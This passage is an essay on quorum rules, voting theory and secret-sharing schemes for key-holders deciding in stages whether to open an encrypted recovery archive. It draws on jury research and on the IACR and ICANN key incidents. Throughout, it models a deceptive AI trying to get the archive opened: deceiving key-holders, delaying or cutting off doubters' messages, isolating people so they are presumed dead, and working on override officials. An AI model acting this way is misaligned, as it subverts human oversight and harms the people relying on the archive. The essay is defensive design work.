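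Weighting votes by accuracy can give one person a great deal of power. A key-holder who is right 90% of the time should count for more than five who are right 60% of the time. In a group with one key-holder of the first kind and eight of the second, if wrongly approving and wrongly refusing were equally bad, the expert's view should prevail unless at least seven of the others disagreed. An AI would then know exactly whom to deceive, which is a good reason to give key-holders equal votes even when some are more accurate than others.

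Ben-Yashar and Nitzan's *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (1997) extended the theory to cover, among other things, people who recognise one kind of situation better than the other. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024) expresses the odds for such cases using two probabilities. Here, they are the chance that a key-holder approves a safe opening and the chance that the same person approves an unsafe one, and the quorum depends heavily on both.

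| Key-holders | Quorum at a loss ratio of 0.05 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time | 1 | 5 | 8 | Not even 9 is enough |
| Right 70% of the time | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Right 80% of the time | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Optimistic (approve 90% of safe openings and 50% of unsafe ones) | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Timid (approve 50% of safe openings and 10% of unsafe ones) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The quorum never falls along any row, which supports raising it as the stakes grow. But the last two groups are right as often on average as the 70% group, and for the final stage one needs all nine votes while the other needs only five. Optimists tend to approve, so a refusal from one is much stronger evidence than an approval, and a single refusal can be enough to stop the opening.

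Nobody has a record of how well people judge whether to open recovery archives. The keepers could run exercises with planted contamination, but a key-holder who judges 14 out of 20 exercises correctly could have a true success rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The prior odds are also a guess. Replacing the even odds with the 20% risk of compromise used for the pilot stage would change the four quorums to 2, 4, 6 and 6.

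### Should success lower the next quorum?

Each successful stage is evidence that the next one is safe, and should make people easier to convince. If the sacrificial copy passes a test that catches 70% of contamination, even odds that the archive is clean rise to 3.3 to 1. The votes at stage 3 then need to supply odds of only 3 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, and those at stage 4 need to supply 15 to 1 instead of 50 to 1.

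The argument is correct, but one pass of a fairly good test doesn't provide enough evidence to lower either quorum. Five votes supply 2.33 to 1 and six supply 12.7 to 1, so stages 3 and 4 still need 6 and 7 votes. After two independent passes, the odds are 11 to 1 and the quorums fall to 5 and 6.

It also applies only to contamination the test could have caught. If half of all adversaries would wait for a larger stage, any number of clean stages can at most double the odds against contamination, and the last two quorums stay at 6 and 7.

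The key-holders could also count the same evidence twice. If they know the test result when they vote, it has already influenced their votes, and lowering the quorum because of it would count it again. They should either judge the opening without looking at the result and let the formula add it, or look at the result and leave the quorum unchanged. The second option is more realistic, since nobody could keep a successful test secret from the people voting on what comes next.

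A better reason to lower a quorum is that people need the archive more urgently. As hospitals run out of supplies, the gain from a right opening grows and the loss ratio falls. If the gain from stage 4 quadrupled, its loss ratio would drop from 50 to 12.5, and six votes would be enough.

Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026), in *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, study how the threshold for a decision should change during a single vote. In their model, votes arrive over several weeks, and each day of delay leaves the planner worse off. The planner should decide once one side's lead passes the threshold, which is higher when a correct decision matters more relative to a day's delay. Unless votes tend to arrive late, the threshold falls as the deadline approaches, because fewer votes remain to learn from.

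The new rule was tested on past votes from Polkadot, a blockchain network whose members vote on spending and rule changes. Polkadot already lowers its thresholds over a 28-day voting period. With a 2% error tolerance, the new rule would have decided the median vote on day 11, which is 15 days sooner than the existing system, and would have changed fewer than 2% of the outcomes.

The work of Bhatt and colleagues supports starting each later stage at a higher threshold and lowering it during the vote, but only to a limit. They treat a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection as equally bad, so their planner follows a simple majority at the deadline. If a wrong acceptance were 50 times as bad, the key-holders would still need a lead of five votes on the last day. Their rule also assumes that early voters are no more favourable than late ones, which would be false if an AI delayed messages from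 doubtful key-holders.

### The case for one quorum throughout

If growing evidence roughly offsets growing stakes, the best quorum hardly changes. After two independent passes in stage 2, the quorums for the whole plan would be 3, 5, 5 and 6. A single quorum would be easier to explain in a crisis, and nobody could argue about which stage a release belongs to. Under a rising schedule, an impatient group might split stage 3 into ten small releases and pass each one with the five votes needed for stage 2.

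Using the same quorum at every stage works badly at both ends of the plan. If every stage needed six votes, the key-holders would refuse to release sound verification tools 27% of the time, although a mistaken release would do little harm. If every stage needed five, they would approve 10% of unsafe openings at stage 4. They can prevent the ten small releases with fewer drawbacks by basing the loss ratio for each release on everything an attacker could reach after it, including earlier releases.

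### Why unanimity can backfire

If the last stage requires all nine votes, and key-holders vote honestly and are right 70% of the time, the rule lets through an unsafe archive about once in 50,000 votes but a safe one only 4% of the time. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *A Note on the Possible Advantage of Size Flexibility in Committees*, call it well known that simple majority beats unanimity for a fixed number of equally able people.

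Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that unanimity may not even prevent the mistake it is meant to prevent. Their argument concerns jurors, but it works the same way for key-holders:

1. A vote matters only if it changes the result. Under unanimity, a doubtful key-holder's vote changes the result only if the other eight vote to open.
2. If those eight are voting honestly, their approval is strong evidence. Eight votes in favour and one doubt give odds of about 377 to 1 that the archive is safe.
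3. If both mistakes are equally bad, the doubtful key-holder should therefore vote to open.
4. The other doubtful key-holders can reason in the same way. If all of them did, the eight approvals would mean nothing.

Each doubtful key-holder ends up voting to open some of the time, just often enough that none of them would do better by changing. For nine key-holders with the usual accuracy, even prior odds and equally bad mistakes, that is 77% of the time. The group then opens a safe archive only 52% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time, which is twice as often as honest voters would with a quorum of five. The chance of opening an unsafe archive rises from 14% with three key-holders to 20% with nine, and approaches 23% as the group grows.

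The result is different when a wrong opening is much worse than a missed one. With a loss ratio of 50 and a unanimity rule, doubtful key-holders in the same model vote to open only 16% of the time, and an unsafe archive is opened about once in 3,000 votes. But a safe archive is opened only 7% of the time, compared with 46% under a quorum of seven. For the last stage of this plan, the main danger of unanimity is that the archive stays shut when people need it.

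A quorum chosen with the formula avoids this difficulty. Suppose stage 4 needs seven votes and a doubtful key-holder's vote would decide it. Six others must be in favour and two against, so counting the key-holder's own doubt, the evidence is 6 to 3. That gives odds of 12.7 to 1, which is too low for a loss ratio of 50, so the key-holder should vote no, which is also the honest vote. This works only if the key-holders agree on the loss ratio and on how accurate their judgements are.

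### When key-holders can talk

In that model the jurors never speak to one another, although real jurors deliberate. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) studies juries that can communicate or end in a mistrial. It finds general conditions under which honest voting is stable and unanimity produces fewer wrong verdicts than any other rule.

Discussion helps because a key-holder no longer has to guess what the others' votes would mean. If all the key-holders report their doubts honestly and accept the same loss ratio, they reach the same conclusion and the quorum hardly matters. A possible mistrial helps because it discourages key-holders from voting against their own judgment. If refusal must also be unanimous and a split vote leads to another round, a doubtful key-holder who votes to open could turn a correct unanimous refusal into weeks of further argument.

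Those extra rounds would be a serious problem for an archive. Nine honest key-holders who are each right 70% of the time all agree in only about 4% of votes. They would need around 25 rounds on average to agree, each with fresh evidence. At a week per round, people would wait almost half a year.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested the theory in the laboratory with groups of three and six people, who decided by majority or unanimity, with or without discussion. Under unanimity, a large fraction of players voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. But contrary to the theory, the groups reached fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

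Goeree and Yariv (2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity voting in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*. The rules led to significantly different results when groups voted without discussion. Discussion shrank those differences considerably and improved decisions under all three rules. Some of the groups had conflicting interests, so discussion seems to be useful even when people want different things. Giving key-holders a secure way to talk before voting may therefore matter more than finding the ideal quorum.

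The number of votes required can also affect how long people deliberate. In a model by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, in *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, a committee keeps collecting information until enough members want to stop. Requiring more votes leads to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, and impatient members do more harm under majority rule. The five key-holders whose own hospitals are waiting could cut an investigation short if the quorum were five, but would have to persuade two others if it were seven. However, Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity seems not to encourage discussion as much as some people had thought.

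### Nine votes from one source

The formula multiplies the odds for every vote, which is correct only if the key-holders judge independently. Suppose they form three groups of three, and each group relies on a different laboratory's report. Two groups supply six votes, so a quorum of seven needs votes from all three. Three reports that are each right 70% of the time give odds of 12.7 to 1, far less than the 50 to 1 that stage 4 requires. The keepers should therefore count sources instead of people, for example by requiring that the seven votes draw on at least five separate investigations.

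Even a small chance of a shared source makes a unanimous vote suspicious. If nine independent key-holders all approve, the odds that the archive is safe are about 2,000 to 1. If there is a 1% chance that they all followed a single report, the odds fall to about 16 to 1, because unanimity is much more likely when everyone repeats one report than when nine people judge independently. A vote of 7 to 2 still gives 69 to 1, since two dissents rule out the possibility that everyone followed the same report. With a loss ratio of 50, the key-holders should therefore open the archive after the split vote but not after the unanimous one. When they all agree, they should find out where everyone's information came from.

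No quorum can protect against an AI that deceives every key-holder. If there is a 5% chance that the AI has convinced all nine key-holders that an unsafe archive is safe to open, then even requiring all nine to approve leaves at least a 5% chance of opening that archive.

| Quorum | Chance of approving a safe opening | Chance of approving an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 14% |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 5.4% |
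| 9 of 9 | 4% | 5.0% |

Raising the quorum from five to seven still prevents many ordinary mistakes, but raising it from seven to nine prevents almost no more and makes a useful opening very unlikely. Once the quorum is seven, the keepers should instead try to make the deception harder, for example by having some key-holders inspect the machines in person while others rely on printed records from before the disaster.

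### When each yes leads to another

Key-holders who vote one after another in the open can lose their independence even if their sources are separate. Suppose again that both mistakes are equally bad, and the first two vote to open. A third who has doubts still votes yes, because two approvals outweigh one doubt. The fourth learns nothing from that vote and does the same, so the first two votes decide the outcome. If each key-holder votes for whatever looks best so far, the nine approve an unsafe opening about 16% of the time, compared with 10% if they vote at the same time.

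In theory, people need not behave this way, because strategic voters would also consider when their votes matter. Dekel and Piccione showed in 2000 that the odd predictions about unanimity also hold when people vote in sequence. But *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* found significant differences in behaviour between people voting together and people voting in turn. Key-holders can avoid the problem by discussing the evidence before submitting sealed votes to be opened together.

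Sealed votes don't reduce the momentum that builds from one stage to the next. By the time the key-holders have approved two stages, they have defended the plan in public, technicians have prepared rooms and machines, and hospitals expect their turn. Refusing the next stage would disappoint all of them, perhaps because of a doubt that a key-holder can't fully explain.

Suppose this pressure makes each key-holder 20 percentage points more likely to approve any opening, safe or not. Those who would have approved 70% of safe openings and 30% of unsafe ones now approve 90% and 50%, like the optimists in the earlier table. With a quorum of six at stage 3, the group approves an unsafe archive 25% of the time instead of 2.5%. Raising the quorum to eight reduces this to 2%, and the group still approves a safe archive 77% of the time.

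Momentum is therefore a second reason, besides the growing stakes, to raise the quorum at each stage, and it counts against the idea that success should make the next vote easier. But the size of the effect is a guess, and a quorum of eight would be a mistake if the key-holders had become more timid instead. Keepers who can't tell whether the key-holders have become more willing or more timid could leave the quorum at six and give the later votes to people who took no part in the earlier ones.

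## Enforcing the thresholds when key-holders are missing

A guard with the only key to a vault can open it for three key-holders when the plan requires seven. To prevent this, the keepers can encrypt the archive and use secret sharing to divide the decryption key among the nine key-holders, so that reconstructing it takes at least seven shares. But if three of the nine die, the remaining six cannot open the archive, even if everyone agrees that it should open.

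### Dividing a key

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual method for enforcing a threshold. Two points fix a straight line, three fix a parabola, and in general *k* points fix a curve whose equation contains no power of *x* above *k* − 1. The secret is the height of the curve at *x* = 0, and each key-holder gets one other point on it.

Suppose the key is the number 42, and any three of the nine key-holders should be able to recover it. The keepers choose two more numbers at random, say 5 and 3, and write

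*f*(*x*) = 42 + 5*x* + 3*x*²

The arithmetic wraps around at 101, a prime number, so 110 becomes 9. The shares are then as follows.

| Key-holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 50 | 64 | 84 | 9 | 41 | 79 | 22 | 72 | 27 |

On any curve of this kind, *f*(0) = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3). Key-holders 1, 2 and 3 can therefore compute 150 − 192 + 84 = 42 without knowing the equation. Any other three can do the same with different multipliers.

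Two key-holders who combine their shares learn nothing about the key. If key-holders 1 and 2 do this, the key could still be any of the 101 possible values, depending on the third share. A third share of 43 would make the key 1, a share of 44 would make it 2, and so on. Extra computing power therefore doesn't help an AI that has only two shares. Real keys are far longer, so that nobody can try them all.

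If one person draws the curve, that person knows the key. To avoid this, each key-holder can draw a random curve that hides a secret and give everyone a point on it. The real key is the sum of all nine secrets. *REACTIVE*, a paper by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira about the trustees who hold keys for electronic elections, explains that the original version of this procedure assumes an honest majority and *n* ≥ 2*k* − 1, where *n* is the number of key-holders and *k* is the quorum. With nine key-holders, that covers quorums of three and five but not six or seven. At a quorum of seven, three dishonest key-holders could arrange to know the whole key from the start. Requiring every key-holder to prove that they know the secret numbers behind their contribution prevents this. Specialists have missed this flaw in published work, so keepers shouldn't design their own procedure.

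### A separate secret for each stage

If one key opened all four stages, the three key-holders who released the verification tools could read the rest of the archive too. The keepers should therefore encrypt each stage with its own random key and divide each key with its own curve, so that every key-holder has four unrelated shares. Five people who combine their stage 2 shares then learn nothing about the key to stage 3, as long as they don't bring their other shares. The machine that combines the shares reconstructs the key, so it should belong to the vault.

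Separate keys don't enforce the order of the stages. Seven key-holders could open stage 4 before anyone had tested the sacrificial copy. The keepers could prevent this by hiding a random number in the stage 2 material and making the stage 3 key depend on it. But if an AI then destroyed the sacrificial copy, it would also lock stage 3, unless the keepers had stored the number somewhere else. Encryption also can't check whether the stage 2 test went well, so the key-holders have to enforce that part of the plan by refusing to combine their shares if it didn't.

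Cryptographers have developed several variations on Shamir's method that might suit a staged opening.

A multistage scheme gives each key-holder one share for all the stages. For each stage, the key-holder puts the share and the stage number through a one-way function, such as a hash, and adds a correction that the keepers published for that key-holder and stage. The result is a point on that stage's curve, and revealing it doesn't expose the original share. This saves storage, but four separate shares would fit on one card. It also makes the archive depend on the one-way function and on a list of corrections that has to survive the disaster.

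Hierarchical schemes control who must take part as well as how many. In a method by the computer scientist Tamir Tassa, senior members get points on the curve and junior members get only its slope at given points. The example curve, 42 + 5*x* + 3*x*², has a slope of 5 + 6*x*. Two juniors with slopes of 29 at *x* = 4 and 35 at *x* = 5 can work out the 5 and the 3. Even with more juniors, they can't find the 42, because moving the whole curve up or down doesn't change its slope. One senior with the point 50 at *x* = 1 can then help them find it, since 50 − 5 − 3 = 42.

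The keepers could require that the seven people who open stage 4 include at least two of the three who inspected the machines in person. If each key-holder is available 80% of the time, this rule lowers the chance of assembling a valid group only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.3%.

With a changeable threshold, the key-holders can alter the quorum after the keepers have handed out the shares. Lowering it is easy. If the keepers make a tenth share for stage 4 and somebody publishes it, the key-holders need only six of their own shares to open that stage instead of seven. A higher quorum is much harder to enforce. Nine key-holders can raise it from five to seven by dividing up their old shares again, but any five who secretly kept their old shares can still open the archive. Separate keys are therefore simpler and safer for a plan whose quorum rises from stage to stage.

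### Renewing the shares

An archive might stay sealed for decades, which gives a thief time to steal shares one by one. Suppose each key-holder has a 5% chance per year of losing their share to a thief without noticing. After ten years, there is a 27% chance that the thief has at least five of the nine shares, enough to open stage 2.

The key-holders can make stolen shares useless by renewing them, without changing or learning the key. They jointly choose a random curve that is zero at *x* = 0, such as 7*x* + 4*x*², and each adds the curve's value at their own *x* to their share. The shares of key-holders 1, 2 and 3 become 61, 94 and 40, which still give the key, 42. A thief who has the old shares of 1 and 2 and the new share of 3 gets 150 − 192 + 40, which wraps around to 99. If the key-holders renew their shares every year and destroy the old ones, a thief has to steal five shares in the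 same year. The chance of that happening over ten years is about 0.03%.

Benaloh and colleagues describe renewal for groups of secure devices that hold an election key, and related procedures for removing and adding devices. Key-holders could use the same procedures when somebody dies or resigns. Removing a member lowers *n* but leaves *k* unchanged, so the remaining key-holders need to find a replacement soon. If each key-holder is available 80% of the time, the chance of assembling seven people is 73.8% with nine key-holders, 50% with eight and 21% with seven.

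### The chance of assembling a quorum

The table shows how often enough key-holders can take part if each is available independently.

| Quorum | Each available 80% of the time | Each available 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 99.97% | 97.5% |
| 5 of 9 | 98.0% | 73.3% |
| 6 of 9 | 91.4% | 48.3% |
| 7 of 9 | 73.8% | 23.2% |

If the same people are available throughout, the whole plan can be completed whenever seven of them can open stage 4, because any seven who can open stage 4 can also open the earlier stages. The chance of completing the plan is then 73.8%. It falls to about 66% if the people available change between stages.

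Key-holders who attend may also vote no, which has the same effect as being absent. In the last section, nine key-holders who were each right 70% of the time approved a safe archive at stage 4 in 46% of votes. If each is also missing 20% of the time, they supply seven shares for a safe archive only 16% of the time.

This is a flaw, because a key-holder's absence isn't evidence of whether the archive is safe. Under the quorum formula, stage 4 needs five more votes in favour than against, so a vote of 5 to 0 is as convincing as 7 to 2. Secret sharing can't apply that rule, since it only counts shares. If the keepers set the mathematical threshold at five and relied on ordinary procedure to enforce the five-vote lead, an AI that controlled the telephone network could cut off the doubters until only five supporters remained.

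Absences also tend to happen together. Suppose there is a 25% chance that travel and communications collapse. If they do, each of the nine key-holders has only a 20% chance of taking part; otherwise, all nine can. Each is still available 80% of the time on average, but a quorum of three is possible only 82% of the time, and quorums of five, six and seven are each possible about 75% of the time. Lowering the quorum from seven to five adds less than one percentage point, compared with 24 if absences were independent. The keepers would do better to give people more ways to reach the vault than to lower the quorum.

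### An election that nobody could count

A threshold that requires every key-holder can fail because of one person, as it did for the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) in 2025. Its members voted online for directors and officers from 17 October to 16 November. According to Turner, in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, three trustees each held part of the key to the result, and the system needed all three parts. Two trustees supplied theirs, but the third had irretrievably lost his, so the IACR voided the election and scheduled a new one for 21 November to 20 December.

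heise online's *WTF* suggests that the cryptographers had considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The association switched to a threshold of two out of three and promised its trustees clearer written procedures. If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key, the old rule fails 5.9% of the time and the new one 0.1%. The disadvantage is that two trustees can now read the votes if they collude. A reader's comment under Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, recommends three out of five instead. That would still stop any two trustees from colluding, and with the same 2% risk it would fail less than 0.01% of the time.

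*DNSSEC Key Restore* (Obser and Pels, 2025), a draft on recovering lost keys in the internet's naming system, points out that recovery becomes impossible once more than *n* − *k* shares are unavailable, which is a particular problem for small teams. The IACR had no margin. The plan for the archive has a margin of six shares at stage 1 but only two at stage 4, where the key-holders have the most to lose. The IACR could ask its members to vote again, but nobody can recreate an encrypted archive whose key is lost.

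### The internet's root key in 2020

The operators of the internet's naming system have more experience of missing key-holders. Their root key signs the top level of the system, so that computers can check whether an address record is genuine. The key exists only inside secure devices at two sites, in California and Virginia, and in encrypted backups. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out who can use it. (IANA is the part of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, that looks after the key.)

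Three of seven officers must take part before anyone can use the key. They come from separate organisations outside ICANN. Normally each has a physical key to an on-site safe deposit box holding a card that helps activate the device. The policy gives every card the same published PIN, 11223344, so the security depends on the boxes, sealed bags and witnesses. If the devices fail, five of seven share-holders can recover the key that protects the backup. As in a staged opening, the rarer and more powerful act needs more people, but the two quorums are for different acts and nobody moves from one to the other.

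Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), staff who can't assemble the officers who hold the keys should postpone the signing if there is time. Otherwise they may drill open the deposit boxes on camera, or arrange for the officers to send their keys ahead. If neither site is accessible, or if the devices have failed and the share-holders are unavailable, staff can make a temporary root key.

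ICANN had to use some of these measures in 2020, when two emergencies disrupted its signing ceremonies. On 11 February, the day before a ceremony was due in California, a safe wouldn't open. Drilling it took about 20 hours over two days, according to *Root KSK Management in 2020*, an account by the head of IANA (Davies, 2020). The staff worried that the officers, who had flown in for the ceremony, would have to leave before the safe was open. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) reports that the ceremony took place on the evening of 15 February.

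The pandemic then stopped the officers from travelling to the next ceremony, planned for 23 April in Virginia. Spreading them around the world had made collusion harder, but Davies called this dispersal "your worst enemy when recovering from this kind of threat". The sites' designers had allowed for a ceremony without the usual quorum, but nobody had properly defined when one would be justified. ICANN revised its rules on 6 April, and ten days later its board approved four options, which ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) list in order of preference.

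| Option | Who could abandon it for the next one | Reason to abandon it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the ceremony as planned | The vice-president in charge of IANA | Low confidence that it could go ahead |
| Use only officers based in the United States | ICANN's president | Low confidence, or no ceremony possible by 8 May |
| Use only staff in Los Angeles | ICANN's board | No ceremony possible by 19 June |
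| Stop signing the root | – | – |

Stopping would have risked widespread outages, and doing nothing would have caused failures from July. ICANN instead moved the ceremony to California. Four of the seven officers, one more than the quorum required, sent their credentials to four ICANN employees in Los Angeles. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says that only seven people would be in the room, while the officers and others took part by video. Staff didn't make a new root key or drill the officers' deposit boxes. The Register (2020) reports that they had considered drilling, but February's trouble with the safe deterred them.

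Before the ceremony, the network specialist Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without their holders present "will shatter confidence" in the system. ICANN's board accepted that an all-staff ceremony might reduce trust, and tried to limit the damage with an outside auditor, a live broadcast and a way for the absent officers to interrupt. These precautions helped people see what was happening, but for a time one organisation's employees held enough credentials to use a key that the rules were meant to keep out of its sole control.

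The staff signed nine months of records instead of the usual three, in case nobody could meet again that year, and ICANN released them three months at a time. Key-holders could do the same by approving several stages while they can still travel. But the later root signatures didn't depend on how the earlier ones had performed. Key-holders who gave their shares for stages 2, 3 and 4 at one meeting would give up the chance to stop after a bad result.

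### A way around the quorum

If an archive can be opened either with seven key shares or by one official with a drill, an AI trying to get it opened only has to deceive that official. Any override that can open the archive when keys are lost also bypasses the quorum, so the keepers have to judge the archive's security by the easiest way to open it.

If keepers provide no official override, a worried administrator may secretly create one, and that may be the easiest way around the threshold. Benaloh and colleagues note that when a trustee loses a key, people tend to blame the election's organisers, who therefore have a strong incentive to keep copies of all the keys. In a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, the trustees' devices used a threshold scheme and unlocked only with the trustees' fingerprints. But officials also copied the keys onto thumb drives, in case a device failed, and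 stored them in a safe that the election administrator controlled, so one office had every key despite the threshold.

**Substitutes.** Each key-holder can give a copy of their share to a deputy. If each is available 80% of the time, independently of the other, at least one of them is available 96% of the time. The table compares this with lowering the quorum, assuming each person who holds a share has a 5% chance of giving it up to the AI.

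| Arrangement | Chance of assembling a quorum | Chance that the AI gets enough shares |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 9 | 73.8% | 1 in 39 million |
| 7 of 9, each with a deputy | 99.6% | 1 in 400,000 |
| 5 of 9 | 98.0% | 1 in 30,000 |

Deputies are better than a lower quorum on both measures. The very small chances in the last column depend on the AI having to win over each person separately, so a trick that works on everyone would make them much larger. The ranking should still hold if most of the risk comes from individual thefts and bribes.

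Deputies have to be people who don't already hold a key. Benaloh and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each of three trustees around a table gives a copy of their key to the person on the left, so any two of them have all three keys. If nine key-holders did this with a quorum of seven, four of them in alternate seats would have eight shares, one more than they need. Deputies should also work for different organisations, unlike the four ICANN employees who acted as deputies in 2020.

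**Succession.** A deputy covers a temporary absence, but somebody has to replace a key-holder who dies, resigns or loses a share. The keepers first have to notice the gap. IANA asks its recovery share-holders to prove once a year that they still have their shares. With a threshold of five out of seven, three unnoticed losses would make recovery from the shares impossible.

Choosing successors is harder. If the remaining key-holders choose them, an AI that has won over most of the group can fill every vacancy with its own candidates. It might also create vacancies by cutting off a key-holder's communications until the others presume that person dead. The keepers should name successors before any disaster and require somebody to visit the missing key-holder, or at least their home, before a successor takes over. The group should also carry out routine renewals and replacements in peacetime,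 because both need a quorum and secure communication.

The keepers could let a smaller group open the archive after a public notice and a wait. For example, five key-holders, instead of the usual seven, could open stage 4 after 60 days unless three others object. If each key-holder is available 80% of the time, this raises the chance that enough are available from 73.8% to 98.0%. The wait applies only when fewer than seven are available, so it adds about 14.5 days on average.

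The delay is useful only if the absent key-holders receive the notice and can reply. An AI that had already isolated them could wait out the 60 days. Couriers should carry the notice, and the 60 days should start when the couriers report back. ICANN's four options were somewhat similar, because each fallback had a date or a condition, and the more drastic choices needed a higher authority.

A mechanical time lock on a vault door can enforce a delay more reliably than software can. Cryptographers have designed puzzles that take a computer a long time to solve and can't easily be divided among many machines, but an AI with faster hardware would solve them before the people it was competing with. Someone would also have to hold the share of the key that is released after the delay, and that person could ignore the delay.

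### What to encrypt

ICANN can tolerate drilling and temporary keys because it can replace the root key. Davies explains that the system is designed mainly against undetected access, since a detected intrusion leads to a new key. IANA has also made replacement easier by publishing its next key nearly two years before the planned switch. IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* says this standby period would allow an earlier switch in an emergency. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the planned date as 11 October 2026.

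Drilling can open a locked door when key-holders are missing, but it can't decrypt an archive. A new key can't decrypt files encrypted with the old one, and filming the opening can't make a leaked secret private again.

The keepers should therefore encrypt only what needs to stay secret, such as private keys and specially written software. Open-source programs and clean computers can sit behind doors with several locks, each needing a different key-holder's key. If too few key-holders arrive, the staff can drill the locks in front of witnesses and compare the files with the printed hashes. An intruder could also drill the locks, but the damage would be visible, and checking the hashes would reveal any changes to the files. If the key-holders lose too many shares of the decryption key, the secret material is lost for good, but people can still get the software that runs the hospitals and water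 pumps.
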